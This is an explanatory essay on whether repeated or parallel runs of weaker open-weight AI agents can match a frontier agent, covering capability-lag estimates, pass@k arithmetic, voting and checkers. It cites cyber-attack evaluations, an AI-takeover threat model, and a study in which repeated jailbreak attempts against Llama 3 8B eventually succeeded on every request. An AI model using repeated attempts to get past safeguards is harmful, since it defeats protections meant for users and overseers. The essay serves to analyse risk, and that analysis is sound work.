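# Whether many cheap, weaker AI agents can substitute for one frontier agent

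## The claim that many weaker agents can do the work of one strong agent

A handful of companies own the most capable AI models and sell access to them without releasing the models themselves. Anyone can download somewhat weaker models for free. Some policymakers and researchers treat this gap in capability as a margin of safety, because people working without oversight will mostly be using the weaker models. How much safety the gap provides depends on whether weaker systems, run in large numbers or for a long time, can do what one strong system does.

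### Models, agents and open weights

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. It works in tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long or shorter. What it writes depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training produces. The file that holds them can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Customers send text in and get text back, and the developer can watch what they do, refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own machines and retrain it as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

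A model by itself only writes text. It becomes an agent inside a harness, the software that gives it tools (such as a web browser or a command line), records its work, and calls the model again after each result until the task ends. An attempt is one complete run from a fresh start, and the token budget is the amount of text the agent may read and write during an attempt. A model's performance can vary widely between harnesses, so careful comparisons hold the harness fixed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes one such test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 came within a point of the closed Claude Opus 4.7.

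A frontier agent here means an agent built on one of the most capable models of its time, which in practice is a closed model. A lagging model is one that performs about as well as frontier models did some months earlier.

### How large the lag is

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, compared with three months in Epoch's previous estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. This method favours open-weight models, because it counts one as level if it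 scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. A stricter rule that requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright gives a lag of six months.

The newest figure for the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Any single figure therefore depends partly on the date of measurement. The shorter figure doesn't show that the lag has shrunk since May, because Raschka used a different index from Epoch's and measured the gap on one date, while Epoch averaged over five months.

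Both numbers may be too small. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The lag is probably longer on private benchmarks because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Epoch raises the same possibility about its own estimate. But part of the difference may be spurious, because testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a host that serves a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. On cyber tasks alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months.

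A lag of the same number of months also covers a larger difference in ability if the frontier moves faster. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged Moonshot's previous flagship to be at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, and added that "the months are denser now."

Most people can't run the best open-weight model at home. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated in its September 2026 report that open-weight models generally lag the frontier by about 4.4 months, but that figure compares models that run on somebody else's servers. Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, Tom's Hardware reports, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor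 scored 23 points below. People without a data centre can rent access to the large open-weight models, but they then depend on a host again, although it may monitor them less closely than a frontier developer would.

### The lag as protection

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, were six to twelve months behind. That comfort was partly about national rivalry, but the gap also matters for safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap in cyber skills as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before comparable skills become available without the same safeguards. AISI adds that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a risk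 that nobody can reverse, so the preparation has to be finished by then.

Scott Alexander makes a broader argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and he expects that gap to persist. If closed AI turns out to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, while open-weight AI is dangerous, the closed systems would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage after that too. The argument depends heavily on closed AI being aligned, and he grants that nobody currently knows how to align AI. He also applies it only to the threat of an AI takeover. He expects criminals' early successes with AI to do limited damage and provoke governments into acting.

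The argument also applies to people who are merely careless, who give an agent broad permissions, switch off the safeguards and leave it unattended. If they use a closed model, its developer may notice and intervene, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model. The least supervised agents will therefore tend to run on open-weight models, which lag behind the frontier, and the developers of frontier agents will have seen any trouble those agents can cause some months before.

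How long the protection lasts is less certain than the measured lags suggest. Those lags give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match. Anyone who relies on the lag needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones, and *How far behind are open models* points out that this can't be observed yet.

### The objection from quantity

The objection accepts that weaker models lag behind frontier models but denies that the lag offers protection. The lag is measured by comparing one weaker model with one stronger model, but a careless owner can run many agents, or run the same agent many times. If a hundred attempts by a lagging agent accomplish as much as one attempt by a frontier agent, the owner already has frontier results, and the lag does not provide the expected months of preparation time.

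Falling prices make this more than a hypothetical worry. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in three years. The money that once bought one attempt at that level now buys about fifty of the same length. Hardware still limits how many agents a person can run at once, since downloading a model does not supply the computers to run it. Someone with one machine can run many attempts only one or a few at a time, and a large fleet of agents costs a lot even if each agent is cheap.

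"Quantity" covers several ways of working, which can succeed or fail separately.

With parallel attempts, the owner runs many copies of an agent on the same task, each from a fresh start, and keeps a good result. The copies do not need to communicate. One success is enough if the owner can tell it from the failures.

A single agent can be given retries, so that it attempts a failed step again, or a longer run, with a larger token budget for exploration and checking. Unlike a fresh copy, it can learn from what went wrong, but it can also carry an early mistake into everything that follows.

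Division of labour means splitting a task into pieces and giving them to different agents. This helps if each piece is easy enough for a weak agent and the pieces fit together afterwards. A person or an agent also has to find the right way to split the task, which may be the hardest part.

### Three kinds of group task

Social psychologists met the same problem with groups of people. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, names *The Task Space*

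How well a group performs depends heavily on the task. Early work on this includes that of the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who in 1972 classified tasks by how the members' efforts combine. Three of his types matter here.

A disjunctive task is complete as soon as one member of the group succeeds. When a family searches the house for lost keys, for example, the search ends when anybody finds them. The group should then do as well as its best member, but *Task performance*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oregon, adds that the group has to recognise who that member is. This is trivial with keys, but the one person who has the right answer to a hard mathematical problem may fail to persuade the others.

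A conjunctive task is complete only if every part of it succeeds. A roped party of climbers moves at the pace of its slowest member, so adding a strong climber does not speed it up. If a group can divide the task, matching members to the parts that suit them can partly remedy this, according to the Oregon notes.

The result of an additive task is the sum of everyone's contributions. The University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving* gives the example of a tug-of-war, in which enough weak pullers can beat a few strong ones.

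Parallel attempts help with disjunctive tasks, and adding more agents helps with additive ones. A long task in which each step depends on the last is conjunctive even for a single agent, because one uncorrected error can ruin the result. Many real projects mix these types. When building software, for example, finding a workable design may be disjunctive, while making all the components run together is conjunctive.

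The analogy with human groups is imperfect because a hundred copies of one model are less varied than a hundred people. People know different things, so a new member of a group may bring something the others lack. Copies of one model share the same weights and differ only through chance, their instructions and what they come across in their work.

### What it means to match a frontier agent

Two agents, or two groups of agents, match if they succeed equally often on the same tasks with equal resources. Whether they match can depend on which resource is held equal. Suppose that a lagging agent succeeds at some task in one attempt out of ten and a frontier agent in one out of two, that the attempts are independent, and that a success is easy to recognise. The frontier agent is far ahead when both get the same number of attempts. It needs 4 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of one success,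 while the lagging agent needs 22.

Which option is cheaper depends on the relative price per attempt. If a frontier attempt costs ten times as much as a lagging one, 22 lagging attempts cost about half as much as 4 frontier attempts. If it costs three times as much, the 4 frontier attempts are cheaper. The time needed depends on whether there is enough hardware to run the attempts in parallel. Running 22 attempts at once takes about as long as running one, while running them one after another takes 22 times as long.

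Comparing models at equal tokens is another standard, because models differ in how much they write. Mowshowitz notes that all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than the closed models use in similar tests. A comparison that counts only attempts lets Kimi K3 use those extra tokens without accounting for them.

The example also shows why comparing many weak attempts with a single strong one is largely inconclusive: the frontier agent can also be run repeatedly or for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take humans 10.5 hours when given ten million tokens, up from 3.1 hours with two million.

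The right comparison depends on the worry. If the worry is that attackers will overtake defenders, the fair comparison is between repeated runs of lagging agents and repeated runs of frontier agents, because both sides can spend more. If the worry is that a particular ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the danger arises once lagging agents can achieve it at a price somebody will pay, even if a frontier agent could do so for less.

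### Reach and reliability

An agent can be weaker in reach or in reliability. Its reach is the set of tasks it can solve at least once in a given number of attempts. Its reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach.

Two agents with the same average score on a single attempt can gain very different amounts from repeated attempts. For example, two agents could both average 10% on a test of ten tasks, one because it has a 10% chance of solving each task, and the other because it always solves the same task and never solves the other nine. After 22 attempts at each task, the first agent would be expected to have solved about nine of the ten, while the second would still have solved only one.

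More attempts can make up for a gap in reliability, at extra cost, if someone or something can identify the successes. More of the same attempts won't close a gap in reach, so the owner has to change something else, such as the harness, the tools, how the task is divided or the model's training. The boundary between the two gaps is not sharp, so the definition of reach includes a number of attempts. For example, a task that an agent solves once in a million tries is out of reach for anyone who can afford only a thousand.

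Estimates of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones do not distinguish tasks that a model solves less often from tasks that it never solves. An index like Epoch's combines scores from many benchmarks, and either kind of task can lower the score. An owner with time and a modest budget can make up much of the lag by running the weaker agent repeatedly if the lag comes mostly from tasks that the agent sometimes solves, but more runs won't match the frontier agent if it comes mostly from tasks that the weaker agent never solves.

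## Repeated independent attempts at the same task

How many runs of a weaker agent can replace one run of a stronger agent depends on how often each of them succeeds. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

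1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this quantity over a set of tasks. It is an upper limit on the success rate the owner gets in practice, because the owner still has to pick out a successful attempt.

The formula also gives an exchange rate between two agents on one task. The weaker agent matches a single attempt by the stronger one after n attempts, where 1 − (1 − p_weak)^n = p_strong. Solving for n gives

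n = ln(1 − p_strong) / ln(1 − p_weak)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the stronger agent gets five attempts, the weaker one needs five times as many, so the exchange rate stays the same however long both sides keep trying.

When p_weak is small, ln(1 − p_weak) is almost exactly −p_weak, so a weak agent that succeeds a tenth as often needs about ten times as many attempts. The table shows this pattern, with attempts rounded up to whole numbers.

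| Weak agent's success rate | Attempts that match one attempt at 60% | Attempts that match one attempt at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 1% | 92 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 916 | 2,302 |

The number of attempts needed to match the strong agent grows without limit as the weak agent's success rate approaches zero, and at zero no number of attempts is enough. The strong agent's rate matters much less between 60% and 90%. Raising it from 60% to 90% multiplies the number of attempts by only about 2.5.

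### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* provides one direct comparison. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the assessment in July 2026 and updated it in August. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest model at the time, and the company has since published its weights, TechInformed reports.

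One of the tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI built it to find out whether a model can carry out a whole attack, since most cyber tests cover one skill at a time. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over and extracting data. The evaluators give the agent initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

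Kimi K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most reliable closed models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's average includes its one complete run, so the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. Those runs were also less than halfway through the work, because the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge, according to TechInformed.

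Taken at face value, the completion rates imply that a modest number of attempts by Kimi K3 can match one attempt by a stronger model. With p = 0.1, nine attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by a closed model at p = 0.6. Matching one attempt by the model that finished 7 of 10 takes twelve. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish at all, did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April. Kimi K3 would need four attempts to match one of those.

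Ten attempts are too few to estimate the exchange rate precisely, however. Kimi K3's one success in ten is compatible with true success rates from roughly 0.25% to 45% (a 95% confidence interval). If the closed model's true rate is 60%, Kimi K3 would need two attempts to match it if its own rate is 45%, and about 360 if its rate is 0.25%. The closed model's rate is uncertain too, since 6 successes in 10 are compatible with anything from 26% to 88%. Ten successes in a hundred attempts would have narrowed the range for Kimi K3 to between 5 and 19 attempts.

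The simulation also has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off security alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert defenders, who might then close the security hole that the next attempt needs. The attempts would no longer be independent, and nine of them could achieve less than the formula predicts. The institutes also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' capabilities, and ordinary customers would get less from the closed models.

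The other main test gives no exchange rate. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An agent earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. The most severe outcome lets the attacker run any code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached this outcome on 0 of 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

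The exchange rate is undefined when p_weak = 0, because the formula then divides by ln(1), which is zero. Kimi K3's true success rate may still be above zero. If all 41 tasks were equally hard, solving 0 of 41 would be compatible with any success rate up to about 9%, and a 9% success rate would give an exchange rate of about eight. But the true success rate could also be arbitrarily close to zero, so the result sets no upper limit on the number of attempts Kimi K3 needs.

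The tasks aren't equally hard either. In Lee and Brumley's own tests, which allowed three runs per flaw, Mythos Preview reached the most severe outcome on 18 of the 41 flaws. It typically succeeded in two of the three runs on those 18, and in none on the other 23. An exchange rate therefore applies to only one task at a time. Even several failures by Kimi K3 on a particular flaw would be weak evidence about its chances there, since three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 70%.

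Kimi K3 made partial progress, scoring 32.2% overall against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These averages combine early stages that Kimi K3 often reaches with a final stage that it never reached, which makes the gap look like one that four attempts could close.

### Why coverage of a whole benchmark rises slowly

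The best-known evidence for repeated attempts comes from models that are now long out of date. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Lite. In this benchmark, an agent is given real problem reports from software projects and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two closed models, solved 43%.

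In a separate comparison that used the same harness for every model, five attempts by the weaker DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems. That was slightly more than a single attempt by either of the stronger models, GPT-4o (24.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%).

These gains are large but much smaller than the formula gives for an average problem. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem, five attempts would solve 58% of them and 250 would solve practically all. The formula applies to a single task, and p varies between tasks. A few attempts are enough for the easy tasks, so almost all later attempts go to tasks the model rarely or never solves.

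In a hypothetical benchmark, a quarter of the tasks have a success rate of 50% per attempt, a quarter 5%, a quarter 0.5% and a quarter 0.05%. Coverage rises from 14% with one attempt per task to 36% with ten, 61% with a hundred and 85% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 24 percentage points, so each further point takes more attempts than the one before.

Brown and colleagues found curves of roughly this shape across several models and benchmarks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They fitted the curves with the formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. Under this formula, the logarithm of coverage follows a power law: it is proportional to a fixed power of k. The fit was loose in some cases, most clearly on a set of formal mathematical proofs.

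Brown and colleagues also noticed that, on the same benchmark, models from the same family have coverage curves of similar shape when the number of attempts is on a logarithmic scale, with the weaker model's curve shifted to the right. A constant shift on that scale means a constant multiple, so within such a family a fixed number of weak attempts replaces one strong attempt at any level of coverage. This is the most favourable case for the weaker model. The fixed ratio need not hold between families, and it doesn't hold if the weaker model's coverage stays at zero. The Pythia models, an older open-weight family, solved none of the programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark after 10,000 attempts at each one. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

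One of the smallest Pythia models got the right answer to 0.27% of math problems with one attempt at each, and to 57% with 10,000 attempts at each. Some of that gain may be luck, because the test counted a problem as solved if any attempt had the right final answer, however the model arrived at it.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) showed that differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to produce a power law. In the model, failure rates across tasks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The smaller the distribution's parameter β, the more tasks have a failure rate close to 1. Averaging the chance that all k attempts fail over this distribution gives the share of tasks still unsolved, which shrinks in proportion to k^(−β) once k is large.

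Levi fitted the model to Brown and colleagues' data and found values of β around 0.35. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts. The fit also includes a ceiling, the highest coverage a model can reach with any number of attempts. The unsolved share therefore excludes tasks that the model would never solve.

The result doesn't depend on the Beta distribution, which is assumed for convenience. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that it depends on how tasks are distributed near p = 0. The chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially with k. Over a whole benchmark, however, the negative logarithm of coverage falls as k^(−b) if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. This negative logarithm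 is close to the unsolved share when coverage is high. When b is less than 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, so the benchmark has many tasks that the model almost never solves.

The same explanation also covers an exception. In an experiment that repeatedly tried to trick models into answering harmful requests, the success rate against Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible tasks slowed the rise in the average.

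The shape of the curve depends on how p varies between tasks, so an owner can estimate the value of more attempts before paying for them. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates. On artificial data, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the coverage curve directly. But it can't identify tasks the agent will never solve. A task with no successes in a hundred attempts may have a success rate of 0.5% or zero, and the forecast depends on the success rates the fitted distribution assigns to such tasks.

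### Blind spots that every copy shares

Attempts by copies of one model are independent, as the formula requires, if each copy starts afresh and makes its own random choices. But all the copies have the same probability of success, p, on a given task. If one copy has no chance because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, the others have no chance either. A long run of failures is therefore evidence that p is low, so after thirty failures an owner should expect the next attempt to have a lower chance of success than the benchmark average.

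Levi also modeled correlated attempts, where k attempts count as a smaller "effective" number of independent ones. With a moderate correlation (an exponent of 0.5 in Levi's formula), a hundred attempts count as about nineteen. This model fits Brown and colleagues' data about as well as the one with varying difficulty, so a coverage curve alone can't show which explanation is right. Agents' attempts can become correlated if the agents share notes, read the same misleading web page or use the same faulty tool.

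A model's coverage can level off as the number of runs grows. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems, 32 times each. Lucky guesses are unlikely because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added only 1.5. The researcher then picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another hundred times on each, but it solved none of them.

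That doesn't prove the problems were out of GPT-5's reach. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in a thousand attempts, and even 709 attempts would give only a 50% chance of solving it at least once. Faulty problems may also explain the plateau. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, and more attempts don't help when the answer key is wrong.

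GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released seven months after GPT-5, did slightly better in a single run, scoring 50% on the same problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Seven months is within the range of estimates for the lag between open-weight and closed models. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-5 ran at a medium effort setting and Pro models use more computation per answer. Still, 32 attempts nearly made up for seven months of progress, assuming someone could recognise the right answers. The flattening curve suggests that further attempts would have added little.

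It's often unclear whether an agent's failures come from a shared blind spot. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. New attempts will probably stop at the same step if the model lacks the skill, but some may get through if it loses track of the plan at varying points.

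*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel attempts helped most on question answering and least on tasks in which an agent works in a persistent environment, such as a software project.

### What mixing different models adds

An owner can try to avoid shared blind spots by using several different models. If the models fail on different tasks, their combined coverage can be much higher than any single model's.

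The gain on FrontierMath was small. Epoch pooled the 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other models and harnesses, and coverage rose from 46% to 57% (165 problems). Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by more than one group. The GPT-5 runs contributed only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because it was the only system with access to web search. Adding a different tool may therefore have helped more than adding a different model.

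In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) directly measured the limit of mixing models, using 67 models from 21 providers. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the questions. That figure comes from only 17 questions, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%. On programming tasks the share was 7.9%. The pool included closed frontier models, so a mix of only its open-weight models can't have a higher ceiling on those answers.

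Researchers usually judge how different two models are by how often they make mistakes on the same questions. Chen proves that these pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two, yet all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. On the mathematics problems, the models failed together about 2.5 times as often as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures. An owner who adds models because each pair looks reasonably different will therefore tend to expect too much from the mixture.

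The ceiling can still leave room for improvement. On 200 hard multiple-choice questions, the best of 15 models scored 85%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. But answer options help a large group, since one of the models may guess correctly. When Chen gave the models a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, they all failed on the same 12.7%.

Varied instructions may provide some of the same benefit. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared groups of agents given the same persona (a role described in their instructions) with groups given different personas. The agents with different personas reasoned less alike and succeeded more often. In every setting, though, reasoning became more repetitive as the group grew. Similar wording is only a rough sign that agents will miss the same things, since two agents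 can reason differently and still overlook the same fact.

Mixing models did not increase coverage of the most severe outcome on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models from six companies, including earlier open-weight models from the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, with three runs per flaw. In the main setup, none of the eight reached that outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview alone reached it on 18. GPT-5.5 did reach it on one flaw when run in a different harness, OpenAI's own coding tool.

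## Choosing the right result from many attempts

High coverage is useless to an owner who can't tell which attempt succeeded. If an agent solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and its owner runs it a thousand times, about ten results will be right. But if the owner picks one at random, the chance of picking a right one is only 1%, the same as after a single attempt.

To do better, the owner needs a way to recognise right results. An exact checker never accepts a wrong one. The standard example is a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. With an exact checker, the owner can keep running the agent until a result passes, so the success rate can rise as high as coverage. Rejecting some right results does little harm, because more attempts make up for them.

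Checkers, such as software tests or another model acting as a judge, sometimes accept wrong results. Someone without a checker can still run the agent many times and keep the most common answer.

### Voting on the answer

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets it out, assumes that there are exactly two options, that all voters are equally likely to be right, that each is right more often than not, and that they vote independently. If an odd number n of voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

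Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over every i greater than n/2

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i voters out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 61 of them choose the right option, and the number seldom falls as low as 50. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and the majority is right about 2% of the time.

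As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often to a question. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, where it discards the rare successes. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one needs more votes than any single wrong one. In the example with a 1% success rate, the ten right answers win only if no single wrong answer appears ten or more times among the other 990. Voting on each small step of a long task can work better if the model usually gets single steps right.

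Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the loss in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), using 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time. Voting achieved almost none of that gain. However, the models were small, and most had to answer before reasoning, so models that reason first may gain more.

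The copies could also read each other's answers and revise their own. In teams of five, two rounds of revision raised accuracy on the school problems from 34% to 62%. But the gain was practically the same with one teammate as with 29, so it probably came mostly from reasoning again.

Averaging did little better than voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the models problems that call for a rough numerical estimate, and averaged the copies' answers. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the right number 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 copies did so 33.4% of the time. At least one of the 30 was that close on 57.3% of the problems, but nothing distinguished it from the others. Averaging cancels random errors but not bias that all the copies share, which accounted for about 87% of the squared error.

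### Mistakes that different models share

An owner could instead take a vote across different models, which would help if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In a collection covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. In another covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, which suggests that models will still share mistakes as they improve.

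Some of these shared mistakes come from errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On a few of them, nearly every model gave the same "wrong" answer, and faulty questions explained at least some of that agreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into an effective number of independent votes:

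effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, every vote counts in full, and if r is 1, all the votes together count as one. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

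A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation, a majority vote of independent voters with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. Weighting the models' votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of that gap. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

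Studies of law and forecasting found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, however many there were. For people with a correlation of 0.2, the limit would be five.

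The accuracy gained from using a very large committee depends on which models it contains. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculated the limit of this gain from correlations measured between the errors of open-weight models from different families. If each member is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many members would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time.

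Voting across models sometimes beats a stronger model. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModelSwitch, which asks one model the same question several times and stops if all its answers agree. If they differ, it asks a second model too and takes a weighted vote. This works because a model's answers tend to agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. With up to 16 answers per question, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, together scored 79.7% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.3% for voting among Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers alone. The pair also beat the larger GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but those gave only one answer per question. All four models are now long out of date. ModelSwitch also can't catch the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

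### The limit set by false acceptances

A checker can pick out a correct result that too few attempts reach for it to win a vote among them. An accepted result is less trustworthy the more often the checker accepts wrong ones.

Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the rate at which the checker accepts right results, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted results that are right is therefore

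pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts 90% of right results and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent is right in 30% of its attempts, about 89% of the accepted results are right. If the agent is right in only 1% of its attempts, that share drops to about 15%. In a thousand attempts, this weaker agent produces 10 right results and 990 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 9 of the right results and about 50 of the wrong ones. Another thousand attempts would add about the same numbers, so more sampling doesn't change the share of accepted results that are right.

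The formula is easier to use with odds. When the checker accepts a result, the odds that it is right are multiplied by t/f, which is 18 in this example, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. With this checker, accepted results are more often right than wrong only if the agent succeeds in more than about 5% of its attempts.

If a frontier agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts, the checker's false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% for the 1% agent's accepted results to be as trustworthy as a single unchecked attempt by the frontier agent. If the frontier agent's owner also used the original checker, 96% of that agent's accepted results would be right.

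A second checker can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both have the rates above and the owner keeps only results that pass both, the share of kept results that are correct rises from 15% to 77% for the 1% agent. Running the same tests twice adds nothing, and a second model may make the same errors as the first. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

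### Weak programmers and incomplete tests

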